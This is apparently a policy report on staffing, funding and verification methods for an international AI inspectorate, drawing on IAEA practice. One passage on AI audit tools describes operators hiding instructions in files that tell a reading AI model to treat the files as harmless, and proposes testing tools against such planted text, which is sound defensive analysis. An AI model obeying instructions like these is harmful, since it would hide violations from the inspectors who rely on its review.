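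A data centre could use all of these methods. Inspectors could follow a marked route, compare the network cables with an album of approved photographs, and leave both the album and the drawings on site under two seals. With two hours' notice, an operator would struggle to empty a hall of servers but could still stop a program or destroy an encryption key, which takes seconds. Surprise visits would therefore be much more useful for checking racks and cables than for checking software.

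### Instruments that give only an answer

With some instruments, inspectors might not need to see the secret. Goldston and colleagues suggest cameras with software that detects changes in a plant's pipework and reports them without releasing the pictures. Each instrument would send only two bits of information, perhaps every six hours. One bit would show whether the instrument was working, and the other would indicate either "nominal operation" or "human verification required".

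A thousand instruments of this kind would send 8,000 bits a day. At that rate, transmitting a one-terabyte model out of a building would take a billion days. False alarms are a bigger concern, because each one brings in a person who sees more than the instrument reveals. If one reading in 10,000 were a false alarm, the thousand instruments would cause 146 unnecessary visits a year.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar idea in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes an American plan for a missile factory sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

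Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret if inspectors may choose the question. Suppose an instrument reports whether a training run was larger than a given size, and inspectors know only that the run used between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. By halving the remaining range with each question (on a logarithmic scale), they could determine the run's size to within about 0.7 per cent after ten questions. The agreement would therefore have to fix the question in advance, for example whether the run exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

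Both sides also need to trust the device. The host wants proof that the device sends nothing except the answer, and the inspectorate wants proof that the answer is true. One solution is to build a batch of identical devices and let each side choose some at random to take home and dismantle. The remaining devices go into use under joint seals. IAEA technicians already deal with much of this problem when they design cameras that the host can service without touching the data.

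### What an AI auditor could carry away

A model's weights (its parameters) are the most valuable thing an auditor could steal in one piece. Someone who copied a one-terabyte model could run it on 16 H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. An inspector who memorised a centrifuge design would still need a factory, materials and probably years of work to use it.

Auditors have little need to hold a model's weights. They can compare hashes and have any computations re-run on a guarded cluster. Ordinary security measures would also help. Auditors could leave phones and laptops outside, use instruments that stay on site, and be searched at the door.

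Training methods are harder to protect because an auditor can remember them, which no search at the door would detect. A useful discovery might be a ratio between two kinds of data, or the order in which a model learns different tasks, and either could fit in a sentence. A discovery that cut the computation needed for training by a fifth would save a competitor about $28 million on a $140 million run.

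The risk therefore depends a good deal on the auditor's task:

| Task | What the auditor might learn | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The site's size, layout and types of chip | Fixed routes and a random sample of racks |
| Checking seals and cameras | Repair rates and staff movements | Cameras only at exits, with pictures stored on site |
| Examining sampled chips | The manufacturer's circuit designs | A laboratory that reports only whether the chip matches |
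| Re-running training | Code, data, methods and saved snapshots | A guarded cluster that reports only whether the results match |
| Testing a model | Its abilities, including military ones | A fixed test that reports only whether the model is above the limit |

Where people do have to read code, the inspectorate could keep the same auditor from working on competing companies. It could also bar auditors from joining an AI company for a year or two after they leave. That would protect secrets but make recruitment somewhat harder, since the people best able to read the code have well-paid alternatives.

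### Who would vet the auditors?

Requiring auditors to hold the host's security clearance would largely defeat the purpose of an international inspectorate. The United States generally gives clearances only to its own citizens, and China is unlikely to clear Americans, so each country would be inspected by its own nationals. Accepting a clearance from the auditor's own government would not reassure the host, because a Chinese auditor's clearance would show the United States only that Beijing trusts the auditor.

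NATO members vet their own nationals for access to the alliance's secrets and accept each other's clearances. An inspectorate could do the same if its members were all friendly countries, but not if they included both the United States and China.

Companies would want to vet auditors too. They might reasonably ask whether an auditor had worked for a competitor or owned shares in one, and require a signed confidentiality agreement. But a company that could reject auditors outright would be choosing who audits it. It would be safer for objections to go through the government and count towards the state's limit on refusals. American law already makes the government an intermediary between the IAEA and the owner of a site. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access*, visits under the additional protocol can take place only after the government has given the owner or operator written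 notice.

The inspectorate could carry out background checks to a standard agreed by all members and share the results with the host, which would keep its right to refuse an inspector. This arrangement goes further than the IAEA's model text, but seems justified because an AI auditor could leave with something immediately useful. It would satisfy most companies' legitimate concerns, but would not give inspectors access to rooms where the host does classified work.

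### Sites that also do defence work

Nuclear agreements protect military secrets mainly by leaving them out of safeguards. Under the model safeguards agreement, a state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a non-weapon military use, such as a submarine reactor. It must tell the IAEA the amount and composition of the material, but the agency learns nothing classified about the activity. The American additional protocol also lets the government exclude activities of direct national security significance.

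An exemption like this would leave a large gap in an AI agreement. If a site set aside 10,000 of its H100s for defence work, those chips could pass a threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a month. Inspectors would know how many chips were exempt, but not what they were being used for. A limit on exempt chips would help only if it left too few to reach the threshold in a practical amount of time.

Separating classified work from the AI computing that inspectors audit would avoid much of the difficulty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible as a best practice. A government could put its classified work in a separate building with its own power and network connections, and inspectors could check from outside that no cable connected it to the halls they audit.

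Where separation is impossible, a multinational team could divide the work. The host's own cleared staff would enter the classified hall, while foreign inspectors would direct the check from outside. They could, for example, pick 300 serial numbers at random and run the cryptographic identity check on those chips through an approved device, without revealing anything about the chips' work. Inspectors could count classified chips this way, but to check any training done on them, they would need something like the guarded cluster, and the host would have to trust that cluster with classified code.

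### Why access that reassures can also expose

Coe and Vaynman give a general explanation for such difficulties, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections that reveal cheating tend to reveal weaknesses as well, so rivals rarely agree to limit their arms and inspect each other, even though doing so should often save them the expense of an arms race.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a small discount for later gains, the condition is:

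[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the cheating side would lose if the deal ended, G is what it would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the effort. The cheating side loses S even if it succeeds, because the model assumes that the other side then finds out.

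If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5, so monitoring needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detection. That chance also has an upper limit, because inspections that reveal too much might give the monitoring state such an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own weapons than keep the deal. If the limit were 60 per cent, the two sides could agree on anything between 44 and 60, but if it were 40, no level of inspection would work.

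Without this upper limit, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the states can add more inspections. Coe and Vaynman therefore look for cases in which the fear of exposure decided the outcome.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. The inspectors belonged to a United Nations commission, but the CIA infiltrated their teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the palaces inspectors wanted to search were his homes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of these places, which American officials took as a sign of guilt.

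A neutral inspectorate would not necessarily solve the problem. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle tell each side only whether the other was complying, but both sides would have to trust it. A Chinese official who knows what happened in Iraq has reason to worry about an international team in a data centre, even if China is keeping to the agreement.

The trade-off is worse for activities that are small, quick or similar to civilian work, and for places where unrelated secrets are kept together. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) makes a similar point about technologies that a country uses for many military and civilian purposes, since inspectors checking one use may learn about the others. The trade-off is another reason a cap on chips would be easier to verify than a ban on a kind of training.

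### From missiles to training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of them. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for managed access if the two did not match. The agreement would aim to warn each side of what the other was doing, without limiting how far either could develop AI.

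Daley starts with the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

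Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. Extra monitoring exposes more secrets, but limiting it leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more monitoring. Better AI analysis improves detection, but it also helps the other side draw unrelated conclusions from the same data. Power recordings are a plausible example. Inspectors might collect them to distinguish training from inference, and an analyst with better software might later use them to estimate the size of a secret model.

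The argument is persuasive for data that leave the site. It is weaker for an instrument that analyses a recording on site, sends out one bit and erases the recording, because nobody can reanalyse it later. Daley mentions cryptographic methods that could show how chips were used without disclosing the training process. A political difficulty remains, because a sceptical legislator may not believe a passing result if nobody can see the evidence for it.

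Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty might have to cover even those uses. They call the trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. They propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where the two sides can run computations without showing each other the contents. They judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They are much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

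The 1987 missile treaty gives this approach some support. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The later plan combined access to a single production site with the sensor, and Coe and Vaynman credit the revised procedures with making the treaty possible. But they also report that Soviet leaders changed their minds largely because they decided their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets; a better instrument alone might therefore not have been enough.

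A guarded cluster would also hold code, data and snapshots from every company under inspection in one place, so both governments' intelligence services would have good reason to attack it. The operators could reduce the damage from a break-in by loading one company's files at a time and erasing them after each check.

The hardest case to handle would be a mismatch reported by the cluster. If one honest check in 1,000 failed because of a faulty chip, 5,000 checks a year would produce about five false accusations. Inspectors could first repeat the computation on different chips, which would reveal no new information. If it failed again, an auditor accepted by both sides could examine the files inside the cluster. The inspectorate would ask to enter the site only after that. Each step would expose more information than the last, but most honest operators would need to go through only the first.

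Nobody has yet built a cluster that the United States and China both trust. Until somebody does, auditors could count chips and inspect cables under rules much like those for inspecting centrifuge halls, but they would have to read the company's code and logs themselves to check a training run.

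## Finding and training the inspectors

IAEA inspectors could quickly learn most of the physical work of an AI audit. But the agency recruits them for their nuclear knowledge, and probably few of them could evaluate a log from a large training run.

### Who becomes a nuclear inspector

New inspectors typically join at P3, the middle of the United Nations system's five grades for professional staff. An IAEA vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), requires a bachelor's degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. Applicants also need at least five years of relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field, and have to write analytical reports in English. Senior inspectors, at P5, mostly plan inspections and manage people. According to the IAEA, they normally need a master's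 degree and at least ten years in the nuclear field.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has to approve new inspectors. Their first contract lasts three years, and staff normally serve for no more than seven. Inspectors later move between divisions, partly to keep them impartial, according to the agency's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P3)*.

A lack of money limits the IAEA's hiring more than a lack of applicants does. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy. In June 2025, 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, because budget constraints had delayed recruitment. In 2016, the IAEA reported that it received about 250 applications a year for inspector jobs and hired 15 to 25 people.

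The IAEA's statute requires it to put competence first when it hires, but also to consider members' contributions and recruit from as many countries as possible. Western Europeans make up 33 per cent of its 1,136 regular professional staff and North Americans 11 per cent. Relative to their budget contributions, the Far East is 52 people short and North America is 31 short. China has 39 nationals on this staff and France has 69.

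A similar balance might suit an AI inspectorate, since it would need inspectors whom both the United States and China would accept. But if it recruited mainly outside those two countries, it would have fewer experts to choose from.

### Six months of training

New IAEA inspectors take a six-month course with ten modules and also practise complete inspections. The agency reports that eleven inspectors finished the course in the year to June 2025 and another eleven started it in March 2025. It ran 78 courses for safeguards staff in the year to June and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities that member states made available.

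An AI inspectorate would need data halls to practise in, and companies might not want trainees near their newest equipment. The inspectorate could instead equip a small hall with a few hundred older chips. Instructors could remove some chips for an exercise more easily than nuclear instructors can remove plutonium. They could also swap labels and falsify log entries, then see what the trainees noticed.

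Recruiting and training inspectors takes a long time. The IAEA advertised the P3 job in April 2025 for a course that ran from March to August 2026, so training ended about 16 months after the advertisement. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Some of a course's technical material could therefore be out of date before the recruits finished it. An AI inspectorate would do better to teach inspection methods in the main course and update the technical modules every few months, for experienced staff as well as new ones.

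### What AI auditors would need to know

The table below is a rough judgement based on the duties and qualifications in the vacancy notices. "Months" means a typical nuclear inspector could learn the skill in less than a year.

| Skill | Use in an AI audit | Typical nuclear inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre engineering | Comparing power, cooling and rooms with the declared design | Months |
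| Chip hardware | Recognising models, spotting swapped labels, running identity checks | Months |
| | Examining a chip's circuits | Needs a specialist |
| Networks | Tracing cables and switches | Months |
| | Analysing recorded traffic | Needs a specialist |
| Distributed training (splitting one training run across many chips) | Judging logs, code and claims about efficiency | Needs a specialist |
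| Security | Checking seals and cameras for tampering | Has it |
| | Finding weaknesses in software | Needs a specialist |
| Statistics | Drawing samples and interpreting discrepancies | Has the basics |
| Interviewing | Questioning operators about their records | Has it |
| | Questioning staff about a possible secret project | Months |
| Report writing | Recording findings that a government may dispute | Has it |

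Distributed training is the hardest skill to replace because it depends so much on experience. An engineer who has dealt with network faults would know roughly how much time they waste and what traces they leave in the logs. A nuclear inspector could learn the vocabulary in a few weeks, but would have little basis for doubting an operator who blamed a slow run on network faults.

Teaching an AI engineer to inspect is probably easier than teaching an inspector to run large training jobs. The IAEA already recruits people with several years of technical experience and trains them in inspection for six months. An AI inspectorate could not provide those years of experience through a course.

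A mixed team would probably work best. Former nuclear inspectors could lead the visit, audit the register, check the seals and write the report, while one or two specialists examined the software. A team that only counted chips could often do without the specialists, provided it could call one when something looked wrong.

### How many inspectors

IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2023, or about 10.8 days per site, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Borchers, in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, puts the number of inspectors at 350, so each spends an average of 40 days a year in the field. They spend most of their remaining time preparing for inspections, writing reports, reviewing camera images and evaluating states.

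An AI inspectorate could start from the same figures:

inspectors needed = sites × days per site ÷ field days per inspector

Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly the size that satellites can detect. Inspecting them would take about 3,600 to 14,300 field days a year, or 90 to 360 inspectors each spending 40 days in the field. For comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

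Both the average per site and the number of inspectors are uncertain. The IAEA says it does its main yearly checks at most of the 700 or so facilities under safeguards, but inspects only some of the nearly 600 smaller locations. If almost all the field days went to the 700 facilities, each facility received about 20 days. The 350 inspectors may also include people who seldom travel. Of the 354 people the IAEA had available for inspections at the end of 2008, 246 were inspectors in the divisions that carry them out and 108 were professionals in support divisions. If about 250 people now do all the fieldwork, they average 56 days each in the field instead of 40.

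| Assumption | Inspectors for 335 sites | Inspectors for 1,325 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 days per site, 40 field days per inspector | 90 | 360 |
| 20 days per site, 40 field days per inspector | 170 | 660 |
| 10.8 days per site, 56 field days per inspector | 65 | 250 |

The number of sites could be too low or too high. Pilz and Heim's estimate was probably too low even for 2023, and companies have built many data centres since. But it also includes data centres that run ordinary business software and have few AI chips, where a short visit might be enough. Epoch AI's database, a newer starting point, lists 99 sites. If inspectors spent 40 days a year at each, about 100 people could cover nearly half the world's AI computing capacity.

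The other half would take more work per chip because it is probably spread over many more sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres far apart with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres too, and the 10-megawatt cut-off would be too high.

The number of inspectors needed could depend as much on the agreement's compute threshold as on the number of sites. At a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing need to check about 30. At five minutes a chip, one person could do this in a morning. For the same chance of noticing that 16 are missing, they would need to check about 1,700, which would take one person 18 working days.

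Inspectors also divide their time unevenly among countries, which averages don't show. *Iran Atomic Inspections Continued at a Record Pace Last Year* (Tirone, 2020) reports that IAEA staff spent 1,103 person-days in Iran in 2019, about 8 per cent of the worldwide total of field days in 2023. An AI inspectorate would probably concentrate on the United States and China in the same way. It might also station people permanently at the most important sites. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Teams of that size at only ten data centres would require 300 people.

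Specialists in distributed training would be a small part of the total. If two of them visited each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database four times a year, for three days at a time, the visits would take about 2,400 working days a year, or about 60 specialists spending 40 days each in the field. An agreement that only capped the number of chips would need far fewer specialists.

The inspectorate would also need analysts, technicians and managers. In 2008, the IAEA's safeguards department had 564 professional staff, or about 2.3 for each inspector in its inspection divisions. At that ratio, an organisation with 90 to 360 inspectors would have about 200 to 800 professionals in all.

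Building such a staff could take years. The IAEA had 56 people working on safeguards in 1969 and 282 in 1979. An AI inspectorate that ran two six-month courses a year, with eleven trainees each, would need about four years to train 90 inspectors and sixteen to train 360. If it also applied the seven-year limit, most of its earliest recruits would have left by the sixteenth year. It would need to replace about 50 of the 360 every year, more than twice as many as the courses could train, so it would have to enlarge the classes or let inspectors stay longer.

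The IAEA could not easily fill the gap with its own inspectors. Ninety inspectors would be about a quarter of its force. In addition, 30 professionals in the safeguards department will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027. The IAEA expects its safeguards workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power, and its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists continuing budget constraints among the department's challenges.

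### What the jobs would pay

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives in private companies.

The IAEA's own figures are similar for new inspectors but higher for senior ones. A P3 inspector's tax-free base salary starts at $71,335, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*. A senior inspector's starts at $103,165, and the agency put the post adjustment for local living costs at $53,749, for a total of $156,914. If the adjustment is the same percentage at P3, a new inspector gets about $108,500. The agency also offers six weeks' leave, a rental subsidy and help with children's school fees.

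Tax makes the pay gap smaller than the raw figures suggest. If an AI engineer paid 40 per cent of income in tax, $500,000 would leave $300,000 and $3 million would leave $1.8 million, or about 2 to 11 times what a senior inspector takes home. Even at the lower end, few people would accept the pay cut for the leave alone.

The inspectorate would not need to match top AI salaries for most of its jobs. The people who check cables, seals and registers could come from data-centre maintenance, auditing firms and customs services as well as nuclear safeguards. If the 60 specialists in distributed training each cost $500,000 a year, they would cost $30 million in total, about a fifth of the IAEA's verification budget in 2022. An agreement that affected the world's largest companies could probably raise that much. At $3 million each, the specialists would cost $180 million a year, more than the IAEA's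 whole verification budget in 2022.

The harder problem might be the pay scale. An organisation that followed United Nations rules would struggle to pay a 28-year-old engineer three times as much as the director of inspections. It could hire specialists as consultants or add a separate technical allowance, though colleagues on the normal scale might resent either.

### How government AI institutes recruit

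Several governments have had to recruit AI specialists on public salaries. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year. More than half of that is a special allowance on top of the civil service salary. After British tax, the maximum is less than a senior IAEA inspector earns. The American government's general pay scale ends at a little under $200,000 before tax.

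The British institute has nevertheless hired experienced people from leading companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Some specialists evidently accept lower pay for work they consider important, especially if they can test models before release. That appeal may not be enough to fill dozens of posts that involve heavy travel, restricted internet access and long days checking other people's records.

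The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the makers of large models, can also borrow national experts on secondment. They work at the Commission for a limited time while their home employer keeps paying them. The IAEA has a similar arrangement for younger staff. Member states funded 57 junior professional officers at the agency over two years, and the 16 countries with such agreements include the United States, China and Russia. The agency's safeguards department is also looking for outside money for up to 20 junior technical posts.

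Secondments would bring in people with recent experience, which matters in a field that changes quickly. But they would be an inefficient way to staff routine inspections, because someone who came for two years and spent six months in training would have only 18 months left for the work. Specialists who always travelled with an experienced inspector could take a shorter course covering evidence handling, safety and the rules of access.

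Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service already causes a brain drain, and advise an AI organisation to learn from it. Such a limit would do the most harm by removing inspectors who know a particular country and its sites well. Iran's removal of about a third of the IAEA's core team showed how valuable that knowledge is. For specialists in AI training, regular turnover might be useful, because someone who left industry seven years ago could have missed several generations of models. An inspectorate could offer long careers to lead inspectors and terms of two to four years to most specialists.

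### Auditors who come from the companies they audit

Hiring auditors from AI companies creates conflicts of interest, particularly when they still own shares in their former employer. An auditor with $2 million in such shares would lose $200,000, more than a senior inspector's annual pay, if a finding of cheating reduced their value by 10 per cent. Auditors could sell their shares before they start. This is harder when the company is private and limits sales, so the agreement might need to require companies to buy the shares back at a fair price.

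An auditor may also have friends at the company or hope to return to it. An auditor on a secondment paid for by the company would still depend on it for a salary and a future job. AI companies could usefully lend instructors and explain their systems, but letting them lend auditors would be unwise. Secondments from universities and from the governments of countries without large AI companies carry less risk, although governments have interests of their own.

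A simple rule would bar auditors from inspecting their former employers for several years. If 15 of the 60 specialists had come from one company, the other 45 could still audit it. If there were only five specialists, the rule might leave nobody who understood a particular training method. A small inspectorate could instead let a former employee explain the company's records to the team, as long as someone else drew the conclusions.

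Some of the IAEA's practices for managing conflicts of interest could help an AI inspectorate. The agency had 280 consultants in June 2025, and its contracts with them include provisions on conflicts of interest and commercial advantage. It also trains hiring managers to look for such conflicts. It moves inspectors between divisions to stop them from dealing with the same country for too long, and an AI inspectorate could move auditors between companies in the same way. But each move would show the auditor another competitor's methods, which would increase the risk of commercial secrets leaking.

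The inspectorate could also train people who have never worked for a leading AI company. Since 1983, the IAEA has trained 191 young professionals from 75 countries, mainly to build expertise in their home countries. The traineeship now lasts nine months. Graduates of a similar AI programme would have fewer ties to the companies and might be acceptable to rival governments. They would need several years of supervised work before replacing the experienced specialists.

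### The IAEA's own AI projects

The IAEA's safeguards department already uses AI, mostly to save its staff time. Besides the software that reviews camera images and sorts open-source information, it has a chatbot built on a large language model that runs on the agency's own computers, without an internet connection. Other software helps process paper declarations. A partly autonomous robot can also use Cerenkov light to check spent fuel in ponds, which reduces the time inspectors have to spend near radiation. Outside safeguards, the agency has issued guidelines for using generative AI and started research projects in areas such as human health, according to the IAEA (2025).

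The people behind these projects would be useful to an AI inspectorate because they know how to test software before inspectors rely on it and how to run a model without letting confidential data leave the building. They have also learned what happens when a camera's view differs from the software's training images.

But their experience is mainly in applying AI to particular tasks, and none of these projects is close in scale to a training run on tens of thousands of chips. The agency has also sought outside advice. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) describes a workshop that brought 30 experts from universities, research laboratories, governments and companies to Vienna that January. A new inspectorate might find a few good instructors among the agency's specialists, but would have to look elsewhere for most of its technical staff.

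### What AI tools could check

AI could do much of the technical checking. It could compare purchase records with the chip register, match repair logs with seal openings, and look for differences between a company's declared training code and the code it ran. A person reviewing 300 lines an hour would need nearly two years to review a million lines of a company's software. A model could read all of it in hours and pass the suspicious parts to a specialist.

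The Vienna workshop concluded that AI already helps sort information and review camera footage, but cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Participants' technical reasons for caution included AI's plausible but false answers and decisions that nobody can fully explain. The workshop's report is now partly out of date. It says that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data", but models have become far better at programming and mathematics since then.

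One argument for keeping people in charge, however capable the models are, is that an accused government would want to question whoever reached the conclusion. It would also have good reason to ask who made the model. If an American company had supplied it, Chinese officials might suspect the model of overlooking that company's violations. The inspectorate could run an American and a Chinese model on the same files and have a person examine anything either one flagged. If each model missed 20 per cent of violations and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4 per cent of them. But models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes, so the real figure would probably be higher.

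Operators would also try to mislead the tools. A programmer could hide a sentence in a file telling any AI model that reads it to treat the file as harmless. The inspectorate would have to test its tools with planted violations and hidden instructions, much as it would test a laboratory by giving it altered chips. It would also have to run the tools on the company's premises or inside a guarded cluster, because using a model on an outside server would mean sending the company's secret code there.

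AI could most reduce the number of inspectors needed by cutting their office work. If an inspector works 220 days a year and spends 40 in the field, 180 are left for everything else. If AI tools saved 30 of those days and inspectors spent them on visits, each would do 70 field days a year, and the estimate of 90 to 360 inspectors would fall to about 50 to 200. The saving would be smaller if the tools raised many false alarms, because specialists would have to investigate each one.

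## Lending, copying or building a separate inspectorate

To staff an AI inspectorate with 90 to 360 inspectors, states could ask the IAEA to do the work, borrow some of its staff, copy its procedures in a new organisation, or leave the job to national bodies. The choice depends partly on whether the IAEA has people or money to spare.

### Does the IAEA have spare capacity?

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million of it, divided as follows.

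| Function | 2026 budget (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Three divisions that inspect and evaluate states | 68.6 |
| Instruments | 25.0 |
| Computer systems | 18.2 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 |
| Laboratories | 12.6 |
| Methods, planning and training | 9.5 |
| Other verification tasks | 3.2 |
| Special projects | 1.9 |

The divisions that carry out inspections get only 40 per cent of the money. An AI inspectorate that borrowed inspectors would still have to pay for its own instruments, computers and analysts.

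The agency proposed a budget increase to cover inflation, but member states agreed to keep spending at the 2025 level, which took €51 million out of the plan for 2026 and 2027. The agency found €4.4 million in savings for the same two years. Across all its programmes, it also lists €159.4 million of activities for 2026 that the regular budget does not cover and that depend on voluntary contributions.

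Many members also pay late. In May 2026 they still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had charged them for 2025, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). By June the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid their contributions, according to *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the budget, and both have increasingly paid late. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) described the crisis as continuing in September.

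The agency has proposed increasing its cash reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget, or about €37 million. EU members supported the proposal in their *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026).

Meanwhile, the agency's workload is growing. It sent about 11 per cent more samples for analysis in 2022–2023 than in 2020–2021, and it is preparing to safeguard a large plutonium fuel plant in Japan and underground stores for spent fuel in Finland and Sweden. According to the European Union, the agency's internal oversight office has warned that the frozen budget may fragment the agency's efforts.

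Inspectors have less work in Iran than they used to, but the agency may need them back there at short notice. Their work there in 2019 was equal to a year's fieldwork for about 28 people. In the latest quarter, they inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). If Iran let them back in, they would immediately have to start reconstructing about 18 months of missing records, and nobody knows when this will happen. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The agency also has to stay ready to return to North Korea.

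When the 2015 Iran deal gave the IAEA extra work, the agency set up a new office for Iran, staffed it mostly with people from elsewhere in the safeguards department, and did not permanently replace them in their old jobs. An AI inspectorate could therefore learn a lot from the IAEA, but should not count on its money or its current inspectors.

### Four options and what they would cost

The IAEA spends about €490,000 a year on verification for each of its roughly 350 inspectors. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has an annual budget of €83 million, or about €830,000 per inspector. The OPCW figure is higher partly because it includes the cost of running the whole organisation. These figures are a rough guide to what AI inspections would cost per inspector inside the IAEA and in a separate body, before any extra pay for AI specialists.

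The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from the moment states have agreed on the rules.

| Option | First useful work | Yearly cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IAEA takes on the work | About 16 months | €44–176 million | AI and nuclear inspections compete for money |
| The IAEA lends ten inspectors | A few months | €5 million | Nuclear safeguards lose experienced people |
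| A new body copies the IAEA's procedures | Two years or more | €75–300 million | Members do not pay |
| National bodies develop their own methods | Immediately | Depends on the country | Other countries do not believe the results |

If the IAEA took on the work, it could use its existing training course, equipment stores and arrangements for sending inspectors abroad. The legal basis would be awkward, because the agency's statute provides for safeguards on atomic energy. The agency can also help with other verification tasks, such as those in arms control agreements, if states ask and the Board of Governors approves. But it ranks such requests last, after its legal obligations and the work that supports them. Even the cheapest AI inspectorate in the table would cost about 14 times as much as the agency has budgeted for these tasks in 2026. A government angry about an AI inspection could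 also retaliate by refusing nuclear inspectors.

Lending inspectors would be the fastest way to give an international team some experience. If the IAEA lent ten people, it would lose about 3 per cent of its inspectors and about 400 days of nuclear safeguards fieldwork a year, enough to cover 37 average sites. The borrower could reimburse their salaries, but the IAEA would need about 16 months to recruit and train replacements. It could more easily lend instructors for a few weeks, share its training exercises, and let AI inspectors use the facilities where its technicians test seals and cameras.

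Hiring former inspectors would be better still. If the IAEA's inspector force stays about the same size, about as many leave each year as it hires, perhaps 20. An AI inspectorate could recruit some of them without taking anyone away from nuclear work.

A new body could set its own pay scale and revise its procedures as the technology changed. Much of what it would copy is public, including the IAEA's glossary, equipment manual and model agreement. Written procedures leave out much of what inspectors learn on the job, which is another reason to hire former inspectors.

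A separate organisation would have the same money problems as the IAEA. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and was considering pausing the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. An AI inspectorate that depended on American and Chinese contributions could run short if either country did not pay.

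An alternative would be to charge an annual fee on each of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. A fee of about €15 would raise €300 million, and would be tiny compared with an assumed price of $30,000 a chip. But the inspectorate would earn more as the number of chips grew, even if its job was to enforce a limit on that number. The agreement could avoid this by fixing the inspectorate's total income and dividing the bill among chip owners.

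National bodies can start without waiting for any of this. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models, and American officials already check some exported chips. The main weakness of national bodies is credibility abroad, since China would have little reason to believe an American inspector's report that an American company was following the rules. National registers could also be incompatible. If one country recorded each chip's serial number and another only counted servers, nobody could match shipments between them.

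An international body could check the work of national ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national rules on computing and align them. Nuclear safeguards in Japan already work similarly. It therefore seems sensible for countries to start with national registers in a common format, which a small international team could begin checking while a new organisation recruits its own staff.

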